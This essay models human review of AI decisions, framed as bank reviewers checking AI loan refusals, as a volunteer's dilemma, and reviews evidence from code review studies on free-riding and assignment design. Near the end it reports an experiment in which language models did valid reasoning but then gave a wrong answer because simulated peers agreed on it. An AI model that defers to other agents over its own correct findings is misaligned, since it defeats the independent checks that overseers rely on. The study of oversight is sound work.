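Imperfect checks also change how the mixed equilibrium compares with the others. In the basic game, randomising left more files unchecked than any other equilibrium. When checks are imperfect, with k at 0.1 and four or more reviewers, there are equilibria in which exactly three people always check and the rest never do, and 6.4% of errors escape. Panels of four, five or six that randomise let slightly fewer through.

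There can also be a best number of reviewers when nobody free-rides. *Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014) simulated software inspections with teams of one to ten and found that two to four inspectors gave the best balance of effort and duration. Larger teams found more defects, but the gain was almost gone by seven because inspectors increasingly found the same ones. The simulated inspectors did not slacken as the team grew, so too large a team wasted time but did not let more defects through.

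### A more accurate AI can let more errors through

If checks are again perfect, each file has two reviewers, and a reviewer minds doing a check a thousandth as much as an escaped error, then k is 0.001/q. Each reviewer skips a file with probability k, and both skip it with probability k².

| AI error rate | Each reviewer checks | Both skip | Wrong decisions that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 |
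| 1% | 90% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 0% | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |

In the volunteer's dilemma model, the number of wrong decisions that reach applicants rises a hundredfold as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. Each time the error rate falls tenfold, a check prevents a tenth as much harm, so Ana is willing to check only if Ben is ten times as likely to skip the file, and the same holds for Ben. The chance that both skip the same file therefore rises a hundredfold. Errors are only ten times rarer, so ten times as many reach applicants.

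The effect ends when the AI's error rate q falls to c/L, which is 0.1% here. Below that rate nobody checks, and every further improvement in the AI benefits the applicants in full. But the AI's error rate must fall to one in 100,000 before applicants are as safe as they were with two wary reviewers and an AI that erred 10% of the time. Each reviewer's average loss stays at c per file as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, so the reviewers have no reason to complain.

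A lone reviewer with perfect checks would let no wrong decisions through until the AI's error rate fell to 0.1%. With very large panels, the AI's accuracy has almost no effect on how many wrong decisions go out. With ten reviewers, 60 wrong decisions go out per 100,000 decisions when the AI errs 10% of the time, 77 when it errs 1% of the time and 100 when it errs 0.1% of the time.

Imperfect checks limit how much free-riding can increase escaped errors. Suppose three reviewers each find 60% of errors, a check again costs 3, and an escaped error costs 500. As the AI's error rate drops from 10% to 6.25%, all three keep checking, and the share of refusals that are wrong and go out falls from 0.64% to 0.40%. Below 6.25%, reviewers start to free-ride, and the share rises to 1% by the time the AI errs on 1% of files. For a panel of any size, this rise multiplies escaped errors by at most 1/(1 −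 d), where d is the chance that a check finds an error. That limit is 2.5 for these reviewers and 100 for reviewers who find 99% of errors.

The result also depends on a check being all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models one worker who decides how many minutes to spend checking an AI draft, where each further minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. As the AI improves, the worker cuts checking time by just enough to keep the share of drafts with an escaped error constant. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an escaped error is as bad as losing 600 minutes, that share stays at about 0.85% until the AI's own error rate falls below it. Until then, a better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner". Several reviewers who searched like this would spend the same total time as one, so the share would not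 depend on the size of the panel.

How far a better AI backfires therefore depends on how close checking is to all or nothing. At the bank, it is partly so, because a reviewer has to pull the income records before comparing anything. In Lijo's small experiment, an AI reviewer that was told the drafter's error rate checked more as the rate rose, but it switched from almost no checking to full checking near the point where its costs broke even. The experiment tested one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people.

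In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a single worker makes full effort while the AI is unreliable, but once it is reliable cuts back so far that output falls. There is some evidence that people do ease off. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua compared recruiters who screened job applications using AI systems of different quality. According to Harvard D3's summary, those with the weaker AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically. The recruiters worked alone, so they were relying on the AI rather than on colleagues.

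The detection rate may also fall as the AI improves, because people keep their skill by practising. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model in which workers learn from the cases where the AI fails and forget when they leave cases to it. The rarer the failures, the larger the share of cases people must work through themselves to stay competent. For radiology, the paper puts that share above nine in ten. The problem disappears only if checking a correct output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, makes the same argument about lawyers who review AI-drafted contracts but no longer write any. If the three reviewers' detection rate fell from 60% to 30%, checking would stop being worthwhile at an AI error rate of 2% instead of 1%.

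### What it costs to keep reviewers alert

The bank could try to hold k steady by raising L as q falls. In 2025, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon analysed this approach for an employer who pays for accurate results. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, the reviewer free-rides on the AI, which is usually right even when nobody checks it.

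Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, formally state that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/q as the AI's error rate, q, falls. Suppose the bank pays Ana a bonus for each correct file. Her check raises the chance that a file is correct by qd, where d is the share of errors she finds, so the bonus must be at least c/(qd) to cover the cost of a check, c. If a check costs her €3 and finds 60% of errors, the bonus is €50 when the AI errs on 10% of files, €500 at 1% and €5,000 at 0.1%. The bank pays this bonus on almost every file, because almost every file is correct.

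Yin and colleagues also prove that every other way of rewarding measured accuracy has the same problem. Their proof covers random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with colleagues, so adding a second reviewer and paying the two for matching answers would not help. But for these more general schemes, they show only that pay must grow at least with the logarithm of 1/q, which is much slower growth. Their solution is to plant errors among the files, which raises the error rate that reviewers face.

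Both results assume that the employer cannot fine reviewers. If the bank could fine Ana for each error she let through, the fine would have to be as large as the bonus, which is €5,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. A diligent reviewer would rarely have to pay it, so it would cost her an average of €2 per file at any error rate, which the bank could add to her wages. But few employees would sign such a contract, and most could not pay several fines in a bad month.

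*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a related mechanism in which better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the worker can demand more pay to make an effort.

An employer facing such costs may rationally choose a worse AI because it keeps people engaged, Knowledge at Wharton reports. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 paper that reached a similar conclusion about holding back investment in reliability. The two reviewers in the table together spend almost 40 minutes on every refusal with the 10% system and no time with the 0.1% system. A bank that chose the worse system because fewer errors escape would be paying two people to examine nearly every file, and might do as well without an AI system.

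Bastani and Cachon's other suggestion, AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others, is more attractive in the game. Suppose the two reviewers have perfect checks and the AI errs on 1% of files. If the errors are spread evenly, each reviewer checks 90% of files and one decision in 10,000 goes out wrong. If the errors all fall among the tenth of applicants who are self-employed, the error rate on those files is 10%. Reviewers who know this each check 99% of those files and none of the others. One decision in a million then goes out wrong, and the reviewers do about a ninth as much checking.

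### When reviewers misjudge the AI

That improvement depends on reviewers knowing where the AI fails. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) studies the hypothesis that people judge an AI by what humans find hard, although an AI can fail at tasks people find trivial and succeed at ones they find difficult. If the bank's reviewers wrongly believed the errors were in files with foreign income, they would check those, skip the files of the self-employed, and miss every error.

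Underestimating the AI's error rate multiplies the errors that get through by more with two reviewers than with one. Lijo shows that a lone worker who believes the error rate is 1/m of its true value lets m times as many errors through, as long as the worker still checks something. If two reviewers share this belief, each skips m times as often, so m² times as many errors get through. If the AI errs on 1% of files and both reviewers think it errs on 0.5%, four times as many errors get through. If they think it errs on 0.1%, neither checks, and they let through a hundred times as many errors as they would if they knew the true rate. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none before.

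Overestimating the AI's error rate does less harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, when finding an error takes five minutes on average, trusting the AI ten times too much adds about 33 minutes per task once the later damage is counted, and trusting it ten times too little adds about seven.

Reviewers could learn q by recording what they find, but this is slow when errors are rare. Lijo calculates that a worker must check 352 drafts without finding an error before concluding, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.85%. For a threshold of 0.1%, the same formula gives about 3,000 drafts. The evidence also comes only from files that somebody checks, so a panel that has stopped checking because it trusts the AI will not find out if the AI gets worse.

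### Shared blind spots

Reviewers who read the same file can all miss the same error. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models how long people should spend reviewing AI drafts, includes an error component that no amount of review can remove. The reviewers' game can include one too. Suppose, as before, that a tenth of wrong refusals rest on a false figure in the file that no check can find, and that a check finds 60% of the rest.

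Reviewers can also miss the same errors when every error is findable. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. A lone reviewer still finds 60% on average, but an error that Ana missed is probably hard, so Ben will probably miss it too. The table gives the share of wrong refusals that escape in each case, with q, c and L as in the first example.

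| Reviewers | Independent misses | A tenth of errors impossible to find | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 16% | 17% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 15% | 14% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 16% | 14% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 18% | 15% |

Four reviewers are still the best number, but they now miss about three times as many errors. In these examples, reviewers missing the same errors does more harm than free-riding, which adds only one to three percentage points as the panel grows from four reviewers to ten. A bank that wanted to miss fewer errors would gain more from a reviewer with different information, such as one who can phone the applicant's employer, than from choosing exactly the right panel size.

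The AI's suggestion can make reviewers miss errors. *The Institutional Window* reports that inexperienced readers in radiology gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the AI had suggested the right one, and 19.8% of the time when it had suggested a wrong one. The model should therefore use the rate at which reviewers find an error after seeing the AI's wrong answer, which a test of unaided reviewers may overstate. Because all the reviewers see the same suggestion, it pushes them towards the same mistake.

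Replacing some of the reviewers with AI may not help. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that copies of one AI agent may make correlated mistakes that don't average out. *Odds Law* (2026) proves within its model that adding copies of a single solver cannot reduce errors below a floor set by the mistakes the copies share. A second copy of the system that drafted the refusals would misread the same payslip in the same way.

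### Who bears the loss

The loss L falls on the reviewers, but the person refused a loan loses most. Lijo notes that the cost of an uncaught error is "paid by someone, often someone else". *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives the worker and the institution separate losses from a failed task, because an institution's interests cannot match those of every worker it employs.

Suppose that a wrong refusal costs the applicant 50,000, because a house purchase falls through, and costs each reviewer 500. If a check costs 3 and finds 60% of errors, a lone reviewer stops checking when the AI's error rate falls below 1%. If the applicant's loss is also counted, one check is worth making until the rate falls below 0.01%. Between those two rates, the bank's reviewers rationally check nothing, although one check on each file would prevent more harm than it costs. At an error rate of 1%,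 where the reviewers are about to stop checking, the applicant's stake would justify six independent checks on each file.

Reviewers who care about applicants close part of this gap. If Ana and her colleagues each give an applicant's loss 1% of the weight they give their own, L doubles to 1,000. In the first example, where one refusal in ten is wrong, k falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the best panel size rises from four reviewers to five, and the share of errors the panel misses drops from 4.6% to 2.4%.

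L also depends on whether anybody discovers the mistake. A loan that the bank should have refused shows up as a default, with the reviewers' names on the file. A wrongly refused applicant may borrow elsewhere or give up, and never learn that the income figure was wrong. If only one wrong refusal in ten leads to a complaint, the reviewers' average loss in the first example falls from 500 to 50, k rises from 0.1 to 1, and even a reviewer who works alone has no net gain from checking.

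## What has been observed when several people review automated work?

The laboratory setting closest to the bank's panel is a simulated chemical plant. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all of them students, run the plant's control room on a computer for 48 minutes. Participants ordered chemicals and changed coolant while supervising an automated system, which diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times and announced what it would do each time. They could let a diagnosis pass or check it by opening two raw readings. The experimenters described the system as reliable but not perfect. It never actually made a mistake, so the study measured how often people checked, not whether they caught errors.

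Some participants were solely responsible for monitoring the system. The others were told that the person at the next desk was monitoring the same system, that only the pair's joint performance would count, and that a check by either partner would count for both. Partitions kept partners from seeing each other's screens. This setup is very close to the volunteer's dilemma, because one check was enough and neither partner could see whether the other had made it.

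On average, people working alone checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses (78%), and those with a partner checked 85 (59%). As the theory predicts, each person did less when somebody else could do the job. The theory also predicts that a diagnosis is more likely to go unchecked when two people share the task, but pairs left 13% unchecked, compared with 22% for people working alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that a second person brought no reliable gain, since the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). But if the two groups were the same size, there were only nine pairs, too few to rule out a real advantage.

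The basic game's prediction is wrong mainly for people who worked alone, who skipped more than a fifth of the diagnoses instead of checking them all. A pair could therefore match a person working alone in how often at least one person checked if each partner checked 53% of the time. The partners checked slightly more than that. The pairs' lead was largest in the first eight minutes and nearly vanished afterwards, because people working alone checked more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less.

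Cymek followed this up with two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), in which the automation did fail. Participants worked alone, in pairs that expected to be judged only on their joint result, or in pairs whose members each expected feedback on their own performance. In the pairs judged only as a team, each member made significantly fewer checks than a person working alone and found 25% fewer failures, and the pair together did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each monitored about as well as a person working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

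Even if each person finds 25% fewer failures when working with a partner, the pair usually still finds more than someone working alone. If one person alone finds 80% of the failures, each partner finds 60%, and together they find 84% if they miss failures independently. The pair finds fewer only if a person working alone finds more than about 89%. So either people working alone found nearly every failure, or partners tended to miss the same ones, or the pair's advantage was too small for the experiments to detect.

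Other research has also found that pairs gain little. Cymek and colleagues cite studies from 2000 and 2001 in which crews made about as many errors with an automated aid as single people did. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a partner lowers each person's effort, but not that two people leave more unchecked than one. Larger groups might leave more unchecked, according to a calculation by Sagan that Cymek and colleagues also cite. If each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

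### Did they choose to check less?

Some reviewers free-ride, checking less because they expect a colleague to do the work, and adding a reviewer makes this worse. People also check less when their attention fades over a long shift or when they grow complacent about a system that is nearly always right, and a reviewer with forty files may run out of time. These lapses affect people who work alone too, and adding a reviewer can help if it leaves each person with fewer files.

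Comparing people working alone with people in pairs partly separates the causes. In the chemical plant, lone participants skipped 22% of diagnoses, which can't be free-riding. Having a partner raised the share each person skipped by another 19 percentage points. The participants' own accounts don't show that they chose to skip more. Those with a partner reported feeling no less motivated and no less liable for the result than those alone, much as the students in the seizure experiment said that other listeners had made no difference to them.

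The recovery with individual feedback shows that the partners were able to check more, but not that they had been holding back on purpose. Someone who calculates would check more under feedback because a check now benefits them even if their partner makes one too. Someone who had drifted into doing less would also check more if the thought of a personal result made them more alert. A better test would tell some participants that their partner was careless. A free-rider would then check more, while a person whose attention had drifted would have no particular reason to.

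### Naming one person at Meta

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from software companies, whose tools record who looked at what. Engineers usually have colleagues review a change to a program before it goes into use. At Meta, a change needs only one reviewer's acceptance, and its author can ask either a particular person or a whole team to review it. Asking a team creates a volunteer's dilemma, since each member can hope that a colleague will do the review.

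Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy in a randomised trial with 12,500 code authors. Half could send a request to a team alone, as before. For the other half, the software added one named person to every such request, picked at random from the three it ranked as the most suitable reviewers. Changes in the second group spent 11.6% less time in review. The researchers also tracked how long reviewers looked at each change, in case the people named rushed their work, and found no detectable difference (p = 0.37).

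The trial measured delay, not whether anyone checked less carefully or whether more errors got through. A change at Meta can't go out until somebody accepts it, so it waits when everyone leaves it to the others. The result fits the waiting game, in which people hold out for somebody else to act. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people overlook a message to a team more easily than one addressed to them. Rigby and colleagues take this as proof that the bystander effect is real in code review. That is reasonable if the term covers both explanations, but the trial can't show that anybody was free-riding.

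*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Meta on 15,794 code changes that a model had rated among the riskiest 5%. For a random half, the software assigned one more named reviewer and warned authors who tried to go ahead without an expert's approval. The number of people commenting rose by 5.6% and the number of comments by 6.2%. Authors abandoned 13% more of the changes, but reviewers did not reject more.

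This is evidence against the idea that an extra reviewer makes the group as a whole do less. But the reviewer and the warning were added together, and the warning alone may have made authors more careful. The time reviewers spent looking also rose by only 1%, far less than it should have if the added person had looked for as long as the others and the others had not cut back. Perhaps many of the people named barely looked, or were already reviewing the change, or the rest left more to them. The trial's data can't show which of these happened. In a second trial, Paraspatki and colleagues still added a reviewer but chose that person with a new ranking that gave more weight to real engagement with the code. Reviewing time rose by 11%, although with a p-value of 0.04 the size of that gain is uncertain. At least at Meta, the choice of reviewer seems to matter more than adding one.

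### Changes that nobody reviewed

Data on ignored requests can look like evidence of free-riding when they are not. In *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers*, Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2018) studied 230,090 changes made to four large software projects, including Android, before AI wrote much code. Depending on the project, 16% to 66% of changes had at least one invited reviewer who never responded. The more people an author invited, the more failed to respond.

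This would happen even if nobody paid attention to the other invitations. If everyone ignored one invitation in five, at least one person would fail to respond on 20% of changes with one invited reviewer, 49% with three and 67% with five. The theory is about how likely each person is to respond and how likely it is that nobody does, and the number of people who stay silent doesn't measure either. Ruangwan and colleagues also found that reviewers' past response rates were strongly associated with whether they responded again, which suggests that some people are consistently more willing to respond than others, as in the money experiments.

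AI has since increased the amount of code that needs reviewing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 code changes at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. Engineers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

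The chance that nobody checked therefore roughly tripled, from 11% to 32%. People seem to have done about as much close reviewing as before, while the rest of the extra work got a silent approval or nothing, and this is a likelier reason than free-riding. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. The totals fit this. There were three times as many changes and 21% of them got comments, so the number of commented changes rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. A silent approval, like a click on the bank's "approve" button, may follow a careful reading or none.

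Part of the drop in human review was deliberate. Towards the end of the period, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, without a human check. Changes marked as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they caution that this measure misses many defects.

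Commercial data show a similar pattern. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, quotes the analytics firm Faros AI, which reported that changes merged without any review rose by 31% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani thinks "nobody chose it" and reviewers couldn't keep up. He also warns that Faros sells to this market, so the academic figures deserve more weight.

Open-source projects show a similar effect of volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed changes to AI software from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, both in early 2024 and in mid-2026. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so it probably came from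 the people who submitted most. Among accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in a quarter, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from about half to less than 30%. Reviewers wrote roughly half as many comments per thousand lines as in 2024, whether or not the code showed signs of AI use.

Counts of unreviewed AI code can mislead without a comparison to human-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. But in projects where the sample also included human-written changes, by its counts about 70% of both kinds had no recorded *human* review. Human-written changes were more likely to be reviewed only by humans, and AI-written ones were more likely to get a mixture of human and automated reviews. A missing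 record also doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a maintainer can read a change and accept it without leaving a comment.

These three academic studies of AI-written code show how often changes pass without a recorded human review, the outcome the theory concerns. They compare changes by who wrote them or by how many changes were arriving, not by how many people were responsible for reviewing each one. They therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that adding reviewers makes it more likely that nobody checks.

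They do suggest that the cost of a check, *c*, is higher for AI-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. Even after the researchers adjusted for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance and drew 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code, although He and colleagues saw no increase in rounds. Time to acceptance is a poor measure of effort, but if *c* did rise by 20% in the basic game, from 2 to 2.4 with *b* still at 10, the chance that none of three reviewers checks would rise from 8.9% to 11.8%.

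### Language models as fellow reviewers

When some of the reviewers are language models, the human ones may leave the work to them. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes with an automated review rose from 19% to 84% while human review declined, but the growing workload alone could explain the decline. Whether language models themselves do less when other models are involved is a separate question. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models problems and told them that other models, which the researchers had only simulated, agreed on a wrong answer. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Peers from the same model family lowered accuracy more than a mixed group did. Despite the title, the experiment tests conformity,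 because the models saw an answer to copy and had no laborious job that they could expect another model to do. In one condition 68% of the reasoning was valid but only 23% of the final answers were right, so the models had often done the work and then given the group's answer anyway. A reviewer at the bank would be doing the same if they found the error in the income records, saw two approvals on the screen and approved.

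## How should several people be assigned to one AI decision?

The bank decides who receives a file, who must check it and what happens to a reviewer who skips the check, though it can't choose how selfish or tired its reviewers are. The table applies several arrangements to the basic example, with three reviewers, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2. The last column gives the average staff time per file if a check takes twenty minutes.

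| Arrangement | Nobody checks | Staff time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, nobody assigned | 8.9% | 33 min |
| The same, but a check takes ten minutes | 3.2% | 21 min |
| The same, but each reviewer's stake doubles | 3.2% | 41 min |
| The same, with a personal penalty of 1 for skipping | 3.2% | 41 min |
| The same, with a personal penalty above 2 | 0% | 60 min |
| One reviewer, named or drawn by lot | 0% | 20 min |
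| One named reviewer who is away 5% of the time | 5% | 19 min |
| A named reviewer and a named backup, each away 5% of the time | 0.25% | 20 min |
| The file divided into three parts, one per reviewer | 0% | 20 min or more |
| One reviewer drawn from those who volunteer | 2.8% | 19 min |

### Cheaper checks, higher stakes and penalties

With three reviewers, the chance that nobody checks is the ratio of cost to stake raised to the power 1.5, so halving the ratio cuts the chance by a factor of 2.8. Whether the bank halves the cost or doubles the stake, each reviewer checks 68% of files instead of 55%. Doubling the stake therefore makes the three spend more time in total, but they spend less if the software halves the cost by putting the payslip next to the AI system's income figure, so that a check takes ten minutes. To get the unchecked share below 1%, the bank would have to cut the cost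 to less than a quarter of its present level.

A quicker check may also be worse. If a ten-minute check finds only half as many errors as a twenty-minute one, reviewers have no more reason to do it than before, and those who do it miss more errors. With higher stakes, a reviewer who loses part of her bonus for every wrong refusal can protect herself by objecting to doubtful refusals without reading them, and the bank then makes bad loans. The bank would also have to keep raising the stakes as the AI's errors became rarer.

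Suppose instead that a reviewer who approves a file without checking it incurs a penalty s, whatever her colleagues did. Skipping the check then saves her c − s instead of c, so the equilibrium condition becomes b(1 − p)² = c − s. A penalty of 1 has the same effect on checking as halving c. Once s exceeds c, a reviewer does better by checking even if she knows a colleague has already checked, so all three check.

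A fine on the whole panel works less well. If the bank fined all three reviewers 10 whenever nobody had checked, each reviewer's stake would double, and 3.2% of files would still go unchecked. Each reviewer would pay 0.32 per file on average, the same as with the personal penalty of 1. No panel fine, however large, would bring the unchecked share to zero, because each reviewer could still hope that a colleague would check. A personal penalty above 2 would bring it to zero, and nobody would have to pay it.

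The drawback is duplicated work. The bank spends an hour on each file, and it punishes Carla for skipping a file that Ana and Ben have already examined. It must also find out who skipped. If it inspects only one file in ten, the penalty for each skip it catches has to exceed 20.

### Naming one person

Naming a reviewer removes the dilemma. If the bank tells all three that a file is Ana's to check, it picks the pure equilibrium of the basic game in which she checks and the others don't, so it needs no penalty to make her check. If a computer picks the name at random for each file, one reviewer still checks and the work is shared, so each reviewer averages 9.33, as when they take turns.

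Extra signatures can remove Ana's reason to read the file. If Ben and Carla must also approve it, she may suspect that at least one of them will read it. Once she thinks this is more than 80% likely, she does better by not reading it herself. The bank would be safer removing the other two signatures from the form than keeping them for reassurance.

Naming the best-qualified person every time also overloads a few experts. Rigby and colleagues, who found in a trial at Meta that naming a person shortened reviews, ran another trial there with 28,000 code authors. The software ranked suggested reviewers higher if they had recently spent less time reviewing. Tests on past data had suggested that the top suggestion's workload would fall by 73%, but it fell by only 18%. Code authors passed over less busy people who lacked the expertise, and they picked the top suggestion on 20% of changes, down from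 30%. Random assignment that nobody can override would spread the work evenly, but it would sometimes give a farm's accounts to somebody who can't read them.

### When the named person is away

If Ana is ill, on leave or stuck in meetings 5% of the time, and the letters go out anyway, 5% of files get no check. Two unnamed reviewers would leave 4% unchecked and three would leave 8.9%, so naming Ana is worse than relying on an unnamed pair but better than relying on an unnamed trio. Unnamed reviewers may also be away 5% of the time, but if they know how often their colleagues are away, they check more files when they are at work. Each of the pair would check 84% of files on working days, which keeps each reviewer's overall rate at 80% and the unchecked share at 4%.

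The comparison changes with the cost ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, a pair with neither reviewer named as responsible leaves 25% of files unchecked, so Ana would have to be away a quarter of the time to miss as many.

The 5% also has to cover every other reason Ana might not check. People working alone in the simulated chemical plant let 22% of diagnoses pass unchecked. If Ana skipped checks that often, naming her would leave more files unchecked than the model predicts for an unnamed group of any size.

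The bank can guard against absence by naming a backup. Suppose the system passes the file to Ben if Ana has not acted by three o'clock, and Ben is also away 5% of the time. Both are away for 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of files.

Ben has to know that Ana has not checked the file. If the bank only lists him as the backup, his check matters only for the 5% of files that Ana misses. It is then worth 0.5 to him on average and costs 2, so he would never check, and the unchecked share would stay at 5%. Once he learns that nobody has checked the file, his check is worth 10.

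The 0.25% figure also assumes that the two absences are independent. If a flu outbreak or a computer failure keeps both people away 1% of the time, and each is still away 5% of the time in total, about 1.2% of files go unchecked.

A reliable backup tempts Ana to do nothing. She knows Ben will probably step in at three o'clock, so she can expect 9.5 from leaving the file alone and only 8 from checking it. As when reviewers act in a visible order, the last in line, here Ben, would do every check, and the 5% of files that came up while he was away would go unchecked. To prevent this, the bank has to penalize Ana by more than 1.5 for each missed deadline. That should be fairly easy, since the system records every file it passes on to Ben and her manager can see the total.

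Careless approvals are harder to deal with because the system passes Ben the files that Ana has not touched, but not those she has approved without reading. If her 5% consists of unread approvals, Ben never receives those files and the backup is useless.

### When one check is not enough

A single named reviewer is a poor choice if checks miss many errors. The table shows the share of wrong refusals that go uncaught, assuming that the effort of a check is a fifth of what the check would be worth if nobody else looked, and that reviewers miss errors independently.

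| Errors a check finds | One named reviewer | Three reviewers, nobody assigned | Three reviewers who all check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 8.9% | 0% |

When a check finds half the errors, three unassigned reviewers all check without prompting. When it finds more than about 55%, each sometimes skips the check and relies on the others, so 8.9% of errors escape however accurate the check is. A single named reviewer does better than three unassigned reviewers only if she finds more than 91% of errors.

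Having all three people check never does worse than the other two arrangements, although shared blind spots would make the real gain smaller than the table shows. This takes an hour of staff time per file, and the bank also has to give each person a personal reason to check. If a check finds 90% of errors, Ben and Carla together miss only 1%, so Ana's own check is hardly worth making.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will bar organisations from acting on certain biometric identifications unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rule takes effect. The wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is best read as two named duties to check, not as a pool in which one check is enough.

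### Dividing the file

The bank could also give the three reviewers different things to check. Ana compares the income figure with the payslips, Ben goes through the applicant's debts, and Carla compares the AI system's reasons with the bank's lending rules. Suppose each part involves a third of the work and contains a third of the errors. Each reviewer's part then costs them 0.67 and is worth 3.33 to them, and they know nobody else will check it. So all three do their parts, the file gets one complete check, and each reviewer gets 9.33 on every file.

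Dividing the work adds some overhead. If opening the file and finding the records takes five of the twenty minutes, and all three reviewers have to do it, the total rises to thirty minutes.

A reviewer has too little incentive to check a part that rarely contains errors. If Carla's part takes a third of the work but contains only 5% of the errors, checking it is worth 0.5 to her and takes effort worth 0.67, so she skips it. Other errors are visible only to somebody who reads two parts together. For example, the payslip may match the income figure and the list of debts may be correct, but the size of the repayments shows that the payslip is out of date. If more than 8.9% of wrong refusals are of this kind, dividing the file lets more errors through than leaving it to three unassigned reviewers with perfect checks.

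Absences affect more files when three people each read a different part. If each person is away 5% of the time, 14% of files go out with at least one part unread, though any particular error still has only a 5% chance of being in an unread part.

Dividing a decision also changes who could have prevented a mistake. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) call a person responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, that person could have ruled it out whatever the others did. In their example, each of three factories must dump a load of pollutant into one of the two lakes beside it, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish. If the factories choose at the same time, none can guarantee that all the fish survive, so none is responsible when fish die. If one company controls the second and third factories and sees where the first has dumped its load,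 it can always save the fish, so it is responsible whenever they die.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some way of dividing control makes at least k people responsible for every harmful outcome, then dividing control among only k people can do the same. So a bank that wants two people to be responsible for every mistake never needs a third for that purpose.

But responsibility in this sense does not guarantee that anyone checks. When a single objection stops a refusal and checks are perfect, Ana, Ben and Carla could each have prevented any wrong refusal, so all three are responsible for it, yet they still leave 8.9% of files unchecked. Dividing the file among them helps because then only one person can catch each error.

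### Recording checks and planting errors

The bank can't penalise reviewers for skipping checks, or call in a backup for a careless one, unless it knows who checked. Its log records only who approved. Recording who checked may help even without penalties, since in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, pairs did better than one person only when each partner expected individual feedback.

Viewing time is the easiest thing to record. Rigby and colleagues mention a commercial code review tool that has tracked it since 2006, to identify people who approve a change too quickly for its size. But a reviewer can leave a payslip open without reading it. It would be better to ask her for something found only in the records, such as the monthly income printed on the payslip.

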